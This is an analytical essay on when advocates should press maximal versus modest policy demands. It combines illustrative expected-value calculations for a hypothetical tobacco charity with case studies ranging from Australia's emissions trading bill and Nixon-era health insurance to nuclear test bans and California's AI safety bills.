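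The loss of money is easy to overstate because a movement's budget isn't fixed. If the charity raises $100,000 for a ban, and $40,000 comes from donors who would never have given to a licensing campaign, licensing has lost at most $60,000. Splits and refusals can do more damage, since they can defeat a bill that was about to pass. They are also easier to study because they appear in voting records.

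### When refusing makes sense

Suppose the charity's allies hold the deciding votes on the licensing bill, which is worth 50 units. They think that voting it down would give them a 30 per cent chance of passing a much stricter bill, worth 120 units, in the next parliament. Waiting is worth 0.30 × 120 = 36 units, so they should pass the licensing bill. Waiting would be better only if the chance of passing the stricter bill were more than 50 ÷ 120, or about 42 per cent.

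The answer also depends on what might happen to the smaller bill later.

| Assumption | Pass the bill now | Refuse and wait |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 36 |
| The stricter bill has a 45% chance | 50 | 54 |
| If the stricter bill fails, the smaller one has a 60% chance of passing instead | 50 | 57 |
| The smaller bill has a one in three chance of repeal before it does any good | 33 | 36 |
| Once the smaller bill passes, there is a 15% chance of strengthening it until it is worth 120 | 60.5 | 36 |

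People who refuse a bill often assume that it will still be on offer next year, and people who accept one often assume that they can strengthen it later. Whether accepting the bill is the better choice can depend on either assumption. Delay matters too, because the 120 units should include only the good that the stricter bill does after it passes.

This applies only if the allies' votes decide the result. Otherwise, voting against the bill does little harm beyond the loss of goodwill.

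### Australia's emissions trading bill

In 2009 Kevin Rudd's Labor government tried to create an emissions trading scheme, the Carbon Pollution Reduction Scheme (CPRS), which would have made large polluters hold a permit for every tonne they emitted. The Greens, who had five senators, wanted deeper cuts and fewer payments to polluters.

Labor held only 32 of the Senate's 76 seats, and every other senator voted against the bill in August, so the Greens could not have saved it. Labor then made a deal with the conservative Liberal Party that included more compensation for industry. On 1 December the Liberals replaced their leader with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. The Senate rejected it the next day by 41 votes to 33, as Sullivan (2009) reported in *Australia's Parliament defeats global warming bill*. Two Liberals voted with the government, so this time the five Greens could have passed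 the bill by 38 votes to 36. Albanese (2009) complained in *Greens Join Sceptics To Stop Action On Climate Change* that they had not done so.

Labor lost its majority at the 2010 election, and the new prime minister, Julia Gillard, needed the Greens to stay in power. Together they passed a carbon price, by 74 votes to 72 in the lower house in October 2011 and 36 to 32 in the Senate that November (Marshall, 2011). It took effect in July 2012. Abbott won the next election after promising to abolish it, and the Senate voted 39 to 32 for repeal on 17 July 2014 (National Law Review, *Australia Repeals Carbon Tax*, 2014).

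Labor and the Australian Greens both still defend what they did in 2009. *It's the 10-year anniversary of our climate policy abyss* (2019) reports Labor's claim that the CPRS would have reduced emissions by more than 200 million tonnes. That is about four and a half months of Australia's emissions. In *The Greens and CPRS*, the Greens cite Treasury modelling in which emissions would not have fallen for 25 years under the scheme. Both claims could be true, because emissions can stay level and still be lower than they would have been without the scheme.

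The Greens also say Labor refused to negotiate with them. Crikey, an Australian news site, agrees and says Labor preferred a deal with the Liberals for political cover. If so, the Greens had to choose between the Liberals' version of the bill and no bill.

They did get a second chance within two years, but it is debatable how much better the second law was. Green Left's *Labor rolled the Greens on the carbon price* points out that it covered 500 polluters instead of 1,000 and lacked the main amendments the Greens had insisted on in 2009. But the 2011 package also created a public clean energy bank and a renewable energy agency, and both survived the repeal. The Greens credit the package with over $20 billion of investment in energy projects.

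Much of the dispute depends on whether the CPRS would have survived Abbott. Labor's figure of 200 million tonnes is based on the assumption that it would have. The Greens opposed the scheme partly because any government that tightened it later would have owed polluters billions in compensation. But a scheme that is expensive to tighten may also be expensive to abolish, and companies receiving generous payments would have had a reason to defend it, so the feature the Greens most disliked might have kept it in place. Abbott had won his party's leadership by opposing the CPRS, though, so he would have tried to repeal it.

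### The health insurance compromise of 1974

American trade unions also turned down a smaller measure, and they waited much longer for another chance. In February 1974 President Richard Nixon proposed requiring every employer to offer health insurance and pay most of the premium, with a government plan for people who had no job or couldn't afford cover. The unions wanted a single public insurer for everyone, and Senator Edward Kennedy had sponsored their bill since 1970.

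Kennedy concluded that he didn't have the votes, so he worked out a compromise with Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House tax committee. Under their bill, the government would run the system but private insurers would act as intermediaries. The Senate Finance Committee's *National Health Insurance* (1974), a guide to the rival bills, lists Mills as a sponsor of both this bill and Nixon's, which shows how close the two sides had come. Negotiators for Kennedy, Mills and Nixon met secretly in a church basement, according to Brandeis University's *Senior Statesman of Health Care*.

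The unions would not support the compromise. Max Fine, who ran the campaign group they backed, explained in *Interview with Max Fine* (2007) that the unions expected private insurers to take healthy customers and leave the sick to others. When Gerald Ford replaced Nixon that August, he invited Fine's group to support Nixon's plan. An influential union figure argued for waiting two or three months for the elections and a "veto-proof Congress", and nobody objected. Stuart Altman, who had advised Nixon on health, says in HuffPost's *When Kennedy Nearly Achieved The "Cause Of His Life"* that the unions were also convinced they would win the presidency in 1976.

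The unions were largely right about the elections. Democrats won two-thirds of the House in 1974, though not of the Senate, and Jimmy Carter won the presidency two years later after promising the car workers' union national health insurance. But no bill passed. Carter faced high inflation and wanted to expand coverage in stages, while Kennedy and the unions held out for more. Blumenthal (2007) thinks what they wanted from Carter had no chance of passing. KFF Health News' *Jimmy Carter* reports that Carter later said Kennedy had stood in the way, while Fine blames Carter for never sending Congress more than a set of principles.

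Fine now says of Ford's offer, "Maybe we should have." Kennedy told a historian that his biggest regret was failing to make a deal in the 1970s, according to Mother Jones' *Kennedy and Health Care Then and Now* (2009). The article defends him and the unions on the grounds that few people in 1974 could have foreseen how far American politics would move to the right. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010, 36 years after supporters of universal coverage turned down Nixon's plan. Sledge (2023), in *Policy Escalation*, finds that the structure of Nixon's plans foreshadowed that law.

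However, the compromise might have failed even with the unions' support. The American Medical Association called the Kennedy–Mills bill "socialist", and Fine couldn't recall another senator who sponsored it. After Nixon resigned, Mills's committee approved a version by 13 votes to 12, and Mills didn't want to take it to the full House with so little support. That October, police stopped his car, and his passenger, a stripper, jumped into the Tidal Basin in Washington. He soon lost his chairmanship. According to Brandeis, though, the secret talks failed because Kennedy and Nixon couldn't agree on the terms of a mandate to buy private insurance.

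These obstacles reduce the expected loss from the unions' refusal. If union support would have raised the chance of a compromise worth 50 units from 10 to 40 per cent, withholding it lost an expected 15 units rather than 50. To offset that loss, the refusal would still have had to raise the chance of a plan worth 120 units by at least 12.5 percentage points.

### Washington State's carbon tax

In November 2016 voters in Washington State voted on Initiative 732, which would have introduced the first carbon tax in the United States. According to HuffPost, the tax would have been $25 a tonne in 2018 and risen to $100 over four decades. The state would have returned the money by cutting sales tax and a tax on manufacturers, and by giving low-income households a credit of up to $1,500. The initiative's designers hoped conservatives would accept a tax that didn't enlarge the government.

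That feature turned many left-leaning groups against it. They wanted to spend the money on clean energy and the communities that pollution had harmed most. In Inside Climate News's *Washington State Voters Reject Nation’s First Carbon Tax*, a coalition of 60 community groups said it could not support giving the revenue away in tax breaks, some of them to corporations. By one estimate, the credit would have missed about 340,000 low-income families, and state law would have prevented legislators from amending the initiative for two years. In Audubon's *The Nation’s First State-wide Carbon Tax Was Defeated at the Polls*, a supporter of the tax replied that spending the money would have lost the measure its bipartisan support.

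The initiative lost by 59 to 41 per cent. Scientific American's later claim that divisions among environmentalists and Democrats defeated it is doubtful, because more than 15 per cent of no voters would have had to switch sides, which is a lot to expect from endorsements. Business groups also campaigned against the tax, and legislative staff had calculated that it could cost the state $675 million over four years, according to Eos' *Carbon Tax Initiative Fails in Washington State*.

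The 2018 election was a rough test of whether a united coalition could win. Environmental, labour and minority groups together backed a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy and related projects, but it lost with about 43 per cent of the vote, only slightly more than the 2016 tax had won. Oil companies spent roughly $30 million against the fee, which makes the two results harder to compare.

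The groups that had held out for public investment eventually got it. Democrats won control of the state senate in 2017, and in 2021 the legislature passed a law that caps emissions, sells permits and spends the proceeds largely on climate projects. In 2024 voters rejected its repeal by 62 to 38 per cent. If Initiative 732 had little chance anyway, these groups lost little by opposing it, and a law closer to their first choice arrived within five years, whereas the American unions had neither advantage.

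### Small measures that displace large ones

A small measure can also displace a large one. A *nudge* steers people towards a choice without taxing or forbidding the alternatives. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they had heard people propose nudges in place of stronger policies, but that nobody had tested whether nudges reduced support for those policies. Their main example is a rule requiring electricity companies to put customers on a green energy plan unless the customers opt out.

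In the first of six experiments published in 2019, researchers asked 201 people to imagine that they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject a carbon tax of $40 a tonne. The rest could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. The table shows how many people chose the tax in this experiment and two later ones. In one of the later experiments, policy school graduates made separate decisions about the tax and the nudge, and the researchers varied which came first.

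| Participants and nudge | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| General public, green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| General public, green energy nudge, with the tax's costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| General public, pension nudge, with the tax's costs spelled out | 44% | 44% |
| Policy school graduates, green energy nudge | 76% | 59% |

The pension nudge made no difference to support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have seen the green nudge as a painless way to deal with the same problem, and on average rated it at least as effective as the tax. In some versions of the experiment, support fell by only about 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

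The researchers found two ways to remove the effect. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. Support in the nudge-first group rose to 72 per cent when people learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, and to 73 per cent when they learned that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Learning that the nudge was weak reduced support for it only slightly, from 82 to 79 per cent. The tobacco charity could therefore back shop licences while saying that they would prevent only a small share of deaths.

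Displacement also worked in only one direction. In an experiment with 1,208 people, about 86 per cent supported the green nudge whether or not they had considered the tax first. This suggests that asking for a ban need not reduce public support for licensing. But the choices were hypothetical, and adopting both policies took no more effort than adopting one. Legislators who have just spent a year fighting over tobacco may not want to return to it, whichever bill came first.

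#### The 1963 test ban

Critics of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty describe a similar displacement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections each country would allow. Inspections mattered mainly for underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from small earthquakes. The three countries settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

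According to the critics, this treaty took away the pressure for a full ban. Reports of radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth had frightened parents. Once the three countries moved their tests underground, most of the fallout stopped and the public lost interest. President Kennedy had also promised the military an energetic programme of underground testing to win its support. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests carried out so far were underground, mostly after 1963. Governments didn't adopt a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

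The critics are probably right that pressure fell. But talks on a full ban had stalled over inspections before the partial ban was agreed, and more years of pressure from frightened parents might not have changed that. The Vietnam War also drew peace campaigners away from nuclear testing soon afterwards. The public was not fooled the way people in the nudge experiments seem to have been. Parents wanted the fallout to stop, and the treaty stopped most of it. Its failure to slow the arms race was a loss mainly to people who had wanted a full ban for that reason.

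### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Demanding a large change may also weaken a measure already in force. This is the main complaint about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, an outright ban that 122 countries voted to adopt in July 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined.

Critics of the ban treaty, including the American, British and French governments, fear that it could weaken the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The critics argue that the ban treaty divides the NPT's members and gives dissatisfied countries an alternative to the NPT. They also object that the ban treaty doesn't require every member to accept the most intrusive form of international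 inspection.

Supporters reply that the ban carries out the NPT's own promise of disarmament, which the nuclear powers have neglected. The ban treaty requires its members to keep the inspection agreements they already had, and the NPT doesn't require the most intrusive inspections either.

The record since 2017 gives the critics little support. No country has left the NPT to join the ban. The NPT's review conference failed to agree on a final document in 2022, but Russia blocked that one over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and the 2015 conference had failed before the ban treaty existed. The ban has not displaced many smaller measures either, because there were few to displace. Talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material, for example, had already been stuck for about twenty years. The critics could still be right about a future crisis in which the NPT's members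 need to be united. So far, the ban treaty seems to have done the NPT little harm, but it has not led to the removal of any warheads.

### California's SB 1047

Advocates who give up a large demand to protect a smaller one can still lose the smaller one. Under SB 1047, a California AI bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down. In August 2024 its sponsor, Scott Wiener, weakened the bill further by dropping a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to regulators.

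Opponents still fought the bill as an extreme measure. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, investors warned that it would drive start-ups out of the state, and eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. He did so on 29 September. One of his objections was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, so he was partly criticising the bill for doing too little.

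After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, some AI safety advocates concluded that moderation gains them nothing and that they should push for a pause in AI development. They are right that the bill met fierce opposition even though its demands were small, just as West Indian planters fiercely opposed mild reforms to slavery. But SB 1047 did reach the governor, who vetoed only about one in six of the bills sent to him that year. A bill to pause AI development would almost certainly not have reached him.

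Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a weaker bill from Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement. SB 1047 may have helped make this possible, since Newsom responded to the controversy by appointing experts whose report influenced the new bill. If so, SB 1047, itself a modest bill, helped a weaker one become law, just as advocates of a pause hope their demand will help bills like SB 1047.

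The calculation about refusing also leaves out the possibility of a veto. Passing the licensing bill is worth 50 units only if nobody else can block it. If a governor has a 40 per cent chance of vetoing it, passing it is worth 30 units, which is less than the 36 from waiting. But the stricter bill would have to get past a governor too, so waiting is better only if the 30 per cent chance already accounts for a possible veto.

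## Who should make the demand and in what form

Advocates can often predict that a government will reject their best advice or follow only part of it. They can also predict some of what other campaign groups will do, and what they themselves will do if offered a deal. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how far such predictions change what a person ought to do.

### The best course and the likely one

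The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whose case Estlund borrowed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a well-known version in 1986, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits Holly Smith with the original, from 1978. In the encyclopedia's version, the professor must decide whether to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If he agrees and does the work, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he agrees and then does nothing, the student will get no job. He could do the work, but if he agreed, he would never get round to it.

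Under *possibilism*, people ought to take whatever step belongs to the best series of actions open to them, so the professor ought to agree. Under *actualism*, they ought to choose a step by comparing what would really happen after each one, so he ought to decline.

Possibilism can require a step that leads to the worst possible result, however terrible. Actualism seems to excuse people for their own vices. Econlib's *Actualism Possibilism and Public Choice* discusses a man so angry that he will kill someone tomorrow unless he kills someone slightly less painfully today. Actualism appears to require today's murder, although he could kill nobody. Actualism also seems to contradict itself in the case of a professor who should decline a writing task because he would fail to do it if he agreed. Agreeing and then writing would be better than declining, so he apparently ought to agree and write.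 Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that if he did agree and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail, and his reason to decline would disappear.

The two views nearly agree about what an adviser should say. The professor controls whether he does the work, but a friend doesn't, so even possibilists can say that the friend should tell him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Feldman accepts that the best advice may therefore be false.

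The tobacco charity doesn't control the minister either, so even if the minister ought to ban cigarettes, the charity has to consider how the minister would respond to each piece of advice. Dercon (2024), in *The Political Economy of Economic Policy Advice*, recommends that economists do the same and choose the advice that will help development most, given the political incentives of those in power.

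But predictions of this kind are easy to misuse. Senator Bernie Sanders claimed that a $100 billion tax on Bill Gates could end homelessness in America and provide everyone with safe drinking water. Econlib objects that this is only 1.7 per cent of annual federal spending, which hasn't ended homelessness. That is a fair reason to doubt that the government would spend the money well, but a Congress willing to pass such a tax would have different priorities, so the present one's behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do.

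Unlike Feldman's child, a minister can also follow conditional advice. The charity can say, "You should ban cigarettes. If you won't, you should license the shops." Both sentences are true if the charity is right about tobacco, so the charity doesn't have to mislead anyone.

The economist Clarence Philbrook defended this kind of openness long before the debate about the professor. His paper *"Realism" in Policy Espousal* (1953) attacked economists who recommended a policy because it was likely to be adopted. He pointed out that two pieces of advice are often compatible. For example, someone who believes in states' rights can say so and still give good advice on running a federal programme. He also asked whether a German under Hitler should have proposed a less brutal method of killing Jews, which might have been accepted, or protested against the killing, which probably would have achieved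 nothing. The example makes it hard to believe that the recommendation more likely to be accepted is always the right one.

Philbrook concluded that a policy's chance of success should never outweigh its value. This rule is too strict for a charity that can afford only one campaign a year, but it is a good one for what experts should say they believe.

The dispute over Procrastinate matters more for the charity's own future conduct. Opening with a ban might win a licensing bill worth 60 units instead of 50, as in the bargaining example, but only if the charity then settles. An actualist would ask whether members who had marched for a ban all year would vote for the deal. Unless the chance that they would is better than 5 in 6, the charity should ask for licensing from the start.

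### When part of a policy is worse than none

A charity that can't get a ban can be wrong to seek as much of one as possible. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the *general theory of second best*. If something prevents an economy from meeting one condition for the best outcome, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer desirable.

Goodin (2012), in *The Bioethics of Second Best*, gives a weaker version that applies outside economics: when the best option is unavailable, the next best need not resemble it in any respect. Most people who wanted a new silver Rolls-Royce but couldn't find one would choose a week-old black Jaguar, which has none of those three features, over a new silver Toyota, which has two. The problem arises when several features matter, either because they affect one another or because people concentrate on some and forget the rest.

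*Two Philosophical Issues Surrounding the Structure of Public-Policy Recommendations* (Daoust and Babin 2024) applies this to official advice. Its example is the Danish city of Kalundborg, where a coal-fired power plant, a refinery and a cement factory use one another's waste. An adviser hoping to copy its success might recommend having all three plants and making them cooperate. A government that accepted the plants but ignored the cooperation would have followed three of the four recommendations and probably made the worst choice available.

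They also examined 570 recommendations in 40 documents from four public agencies in Quebec. In 17 of the documents, some recommendations clearly changed the effects of others, but only one document in the collection mentioned a possible interaction. Officials who track progress can make this worse. One Quebec tracker aimed to have 75 per cent of recommendations implemented, regardless of which ones.

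The parts of a cigarette ban also depend on one another. Suppose a ban would do 1,000 units of good if the government paid for customs officers and treatment for smokers, but 100 units of harm without that funding, because smugglers would take over the trade. If the chance that legislators would keep the funding is less than 1 in 11, passing the ban does more harm than good on average. Shop licences have little in common with a ban, but they would do 50 units of good on their own.

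Daoust and Babin consider two ways for advisers to protect themselves. Advisers can recommend only measures that each work on their own, which is impossible for some problems, or they can ask for so little that a government has no reason to drop anything, which may not solve the problem. The charity could instead write the ban so that it takes effect only after the legislature approves the funding.

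People make a second-best argument against the American bill to ban superintelligence, which would also pause the development of advanced AI in the United States. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor, Greg Casar, said that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A pause in one country could do harm if it let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. It could also help by slowing developers everywhere, since they often copy the leaders. The theory of second best shows only that a partial measure can do harm, so opponents still need evidence that this one would.

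### Dividing the work

Different organisations can make different demands. Suppose a new campaign group, which has no access to the minister, also wants a ban. The charity's work would add 3 percentage points to the licensing bill's chance of passing, and the new group's would add only 0.5. As before, each percentage point added to the bill's chance of passing is worth 0.5 units. A ban campaign by either organisation would have a direct effect of 0.5 units.

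| Charity works on | New group works on | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Ban | 2.0 |
| Licensing | Licensing | 1.75 |
| Ban | Ban | 1.0 |
| Ban | Licensing | 0.75 |

In the best division of work, the group with the least influence to lose campaigns for the ban. This fits the radical-flank experiments, in which a radical demand greatly reduced support for the group that made it but did the moderates little or no harm. However, this division is only 0.25 units better than having both groups work on licensing, and the advantage would disappear if the ban campaign set the licensing bill back by half a point.

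A division of roles works only if the minister and the public can tell the groups apart. The groups need separate names and staff, and preferably separate donors. If a journalist found that the charity was secretly paying for the ban campaign, the minister would reasonably treat the demand as a bargaining trick. The difference should also be real. The charity's staff want a ban too, so they should say so when asked and explain why they are working on something else.

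The groups can disagree in public with little risk, and the Austrian experiment suggests that moderates may even gain from it. Disagreement does harm when one group gives legislators a reason to vote against the other's bill, or when the quarrel convinces people that tobacco campaigners can't agree on anything. The Alliance for Secure AI avoided both problems when it praised the sponsors of the superintelligence bill without endorsing their ban.

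Somebody also has to be willing to accept a deal and have enough votes or influence to complete it. Garrison could refuse to compromise over slavery because politicians could compromise without him. The Australian Greens had the deciding votes on emissions trading in 2009, so nobody could pass the bill without them. *The politics of the second-best* (Bertram, 2023) notes that refusing to compromise can look like self-indulgence when other people bear the consequences. That criticism applies much more to a group that can block a bill than to one that can only complain about it.

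### Ten groups and one mistake

Most movements have nobody who can assign these roles, so each group decides for itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this can go wrong even if everyone means well. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it in 1859, and the rabbits became a major pest.

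Suppose a public call for a ban would sink the licensing bill, and ten groups are each considering one. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of groups, then:

> Chance of at least one mistaken launch = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The movement makes the mistake if any one group does. If each group judges carefully but independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, for ten groups and 88 per cent for twenty.

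The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same misleading poll, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure would be closer to 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that one launch is enough to do the damage, which is plausible if a headline links licensing to a ban. But if a small group's press release attracts no attention, the licensing bill is probably safe.

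The problem Bostrom and colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse* also applies in reverse, when any member of a coalition can block an action. If ten groups must all sign a joint statement, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, a good statement will fail 65 per cent of the time.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which groups become less willing to act alone when others could have acted and haven't. If possible, the groups can pool their evidence. Otherwise, each should allow for the possibility that its estimate has the most optimistic error. In one of their models, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but when there are four, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation of the error above zero.

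A cruder rule is for a group to launch only if enough others agree. The table compares the rule's results for the harmful demand and for a good demand whose value each group has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising.

| Groups out of ten that must agree | Harmful demand goes ahead | Good demand goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 5% |

A majority vote would prevent nearly all bad demands, but it would also stop almost every good one that most of the movement thinks unwise, and many maximal proposals look unwise at first. A group that wants to call for a ban might therefore look for two other groups that independently agree, without waiting for a majority. The best number of groups depends on how often such demands turn out to be good and how much damage a bad one does.

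*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has usually been valuable, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. Most British abolitionists would have voted against Elizabeth Heyrick in 1824. But few people remember the campaigners whose badly timed demands ruined a bill, so the historical record may make acting alone look better than it is.

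### When everyone waits for someone else

Philbrook worried that if every adviser supports only positions that already have a good chance of being adopted, nobody can commit to a new one until many others have. He thought the result would be "universal support of the status quo".

A penalty for speaking can have the same effect. Suppose every group would gain 10 units if at least one of them publicly called for a ban, but any group that did so would lose 3 units of goodwill with the minister. A lone group would speak, since 10 is more than 3, but if there were several, each would prefer that another do it. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*.

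If the groups all behave alike and can't consult one another, having more of them makes it more likely that nobody speaks. Speaking gives a group 7 units for certain. Waiting gives it 10 units if another group speaks and nothing if none does. The groups settle at the point where speaking and waiting are equally attractive, which is when each group faces a 30 per cent chance that all the others stay silent. With two groups, each stays silent 30 per cent of the time, and both do so 9 per cent of the time. With ten, each stays silent about 87 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks is 26 per cent.

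A movement may launch too many campaigns for policies that have almost no chance of being adopted, because the group that launches a campaign often gets the attention while its allies share the damage. The same movement may also have too few people who answer officials honestly, because an official who hears an unwelcome opinion may blame only the person who gave it, while the whole movement benefits from the candour.

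The groups can draft a joint statement in favour of a ban and agree not to publish it until, say, five of them have signed. That way no group has to go first, and a demand that only one group believes in never gets published. The number of signatures required should be low enough that one or two cautious groups can't block the statement.

### Conditional, staged and paired demands

An advocate can also reduce the drawbacks of a maximal proposal by making it *conditional*, so that it asks a government to act if others do. This suits problems such as nuclear disarmament, where acting alone puts a country at a disadvantage or achieves nothing. If the condition made each of the nine nuclear-armed states 80 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all nine would agree would rise from the earlier 1 in 512 to 0.8⁹, or about 1 in 7. These numbers are still invented and still treat the states as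 independent, but they illustrate how much a condition could help.

The parties must realistically be able to meet the condition and check that it has been met. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, and several still haven't ratified. The treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 states. It took effect in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons had joined. Governments can also set a condition they expect others to refuse in order to look willing. Advocates should therefore specify who must agree, by when, and who will inspect.

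The American superintelligence bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. It would require the proposed AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. A version that took effect only once China had accepted the same limits would answer the objection Casar described, but it would also give China a veto over American safety law, which supporters of the pause might consider worse than acting alone.

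A *staged* demand sets out steps towards the full policy. A government may take the easy step and never take the others. If a ban needs three separate votes and each has an even chance of passing, the ban has only a one in eight chance of being completed. Britain's generational tobacco law avoids this problem because Parliament voted once, and the minimum age for buying tobacco will now rise every year without another vote. A later government can still repeal the law, as New Zealand's did. Each stage should therefore do some good even if the next one never happens.

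In a *paired* demand, an advocate calls for the maximal proposal while supporting a smaller bill. The charity could say, "Only a ban would end these deaths. Licensing would prevent some of them, and we want this bill to pass." Legislators who privately favour a ban then learn that they have an ally, and the statement protects the charity from the charge of hiding its aims. The pairing also makes licensing harder to mistake for a solution, which should reduce the displacement seen in the experiments on nudges.

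Pairing weakens the charity's bargaining position, because the minister learns that the charity will settle for the weaker bill. Opponents can also quote the first sentence and leave out the others. Researchers do not seem to have compared paired demands with either demand alone. For the tobacco charity, which has little bargaining power to lose, pairing still looks like the best of these forms. A conditional demand suits weapons or AI better, because much of the danger there comes from what other countries do.

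### When to change course

It helps to decide in advance what would count as failure, because a group that has spent a year on a campaign will find reasons to continue. Suppose the charity thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that calling for a ban would raise the licensing bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and a 20 per cent chance that it would lower it by 5. In the earlier calculation, those results had net values of +1.5 and −3.5 units, so the campaign's expected value is 0.5 units. The campaign is worth running only if the chance that it helps is above 70 per cent.

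Suppose that one of the licensing bill's sponsors withdraws and blames the call for a ban. The charity thinks this would happen 40 per cent of the time if the campaign were doing harm and 10 per cent of the time if it were helping. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is helping falls from 80 to 50 per cent, and the expected value falls to −1 unit, so a single withdrawal should be enough to stop the campaign. Six months without one would raise the chance only to 86 per cent.

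The charity should pay most attention to people who could have either supported or opposed licensing. Tobacco companies will call licensing a step towards a ban whatever the charity does, so it can learn little from their attacks. The charity should worry much more if undecided legislators start repeating the accusation, or if allied doctors ask for their names to be removed from its letters. A fall in donations to licensing groups would matter too, unless donations to all health charities had fallen.

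Heyrick's case for asking for more is stronger if the industry fights a modest licence as fiercely as it would fight a ban. If several legislators promise in writing to co-sponsor a ban once others join, the forecast of near-zero support was probably wrong. A minister's request for a draft is even stronger evidence against that forecast, because ministers seldom spend officials' time on ideas they have already ruled out.

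The charity should also watch what other groups are doing. If three new organisations begin campaigning for a ban, the charity's own campaign will probably add less, and it may do more good by returning to licensing. If the only group negotiating over licensing closes, the charity may have to take its place, even in the middle of a successful campaign for a ban.
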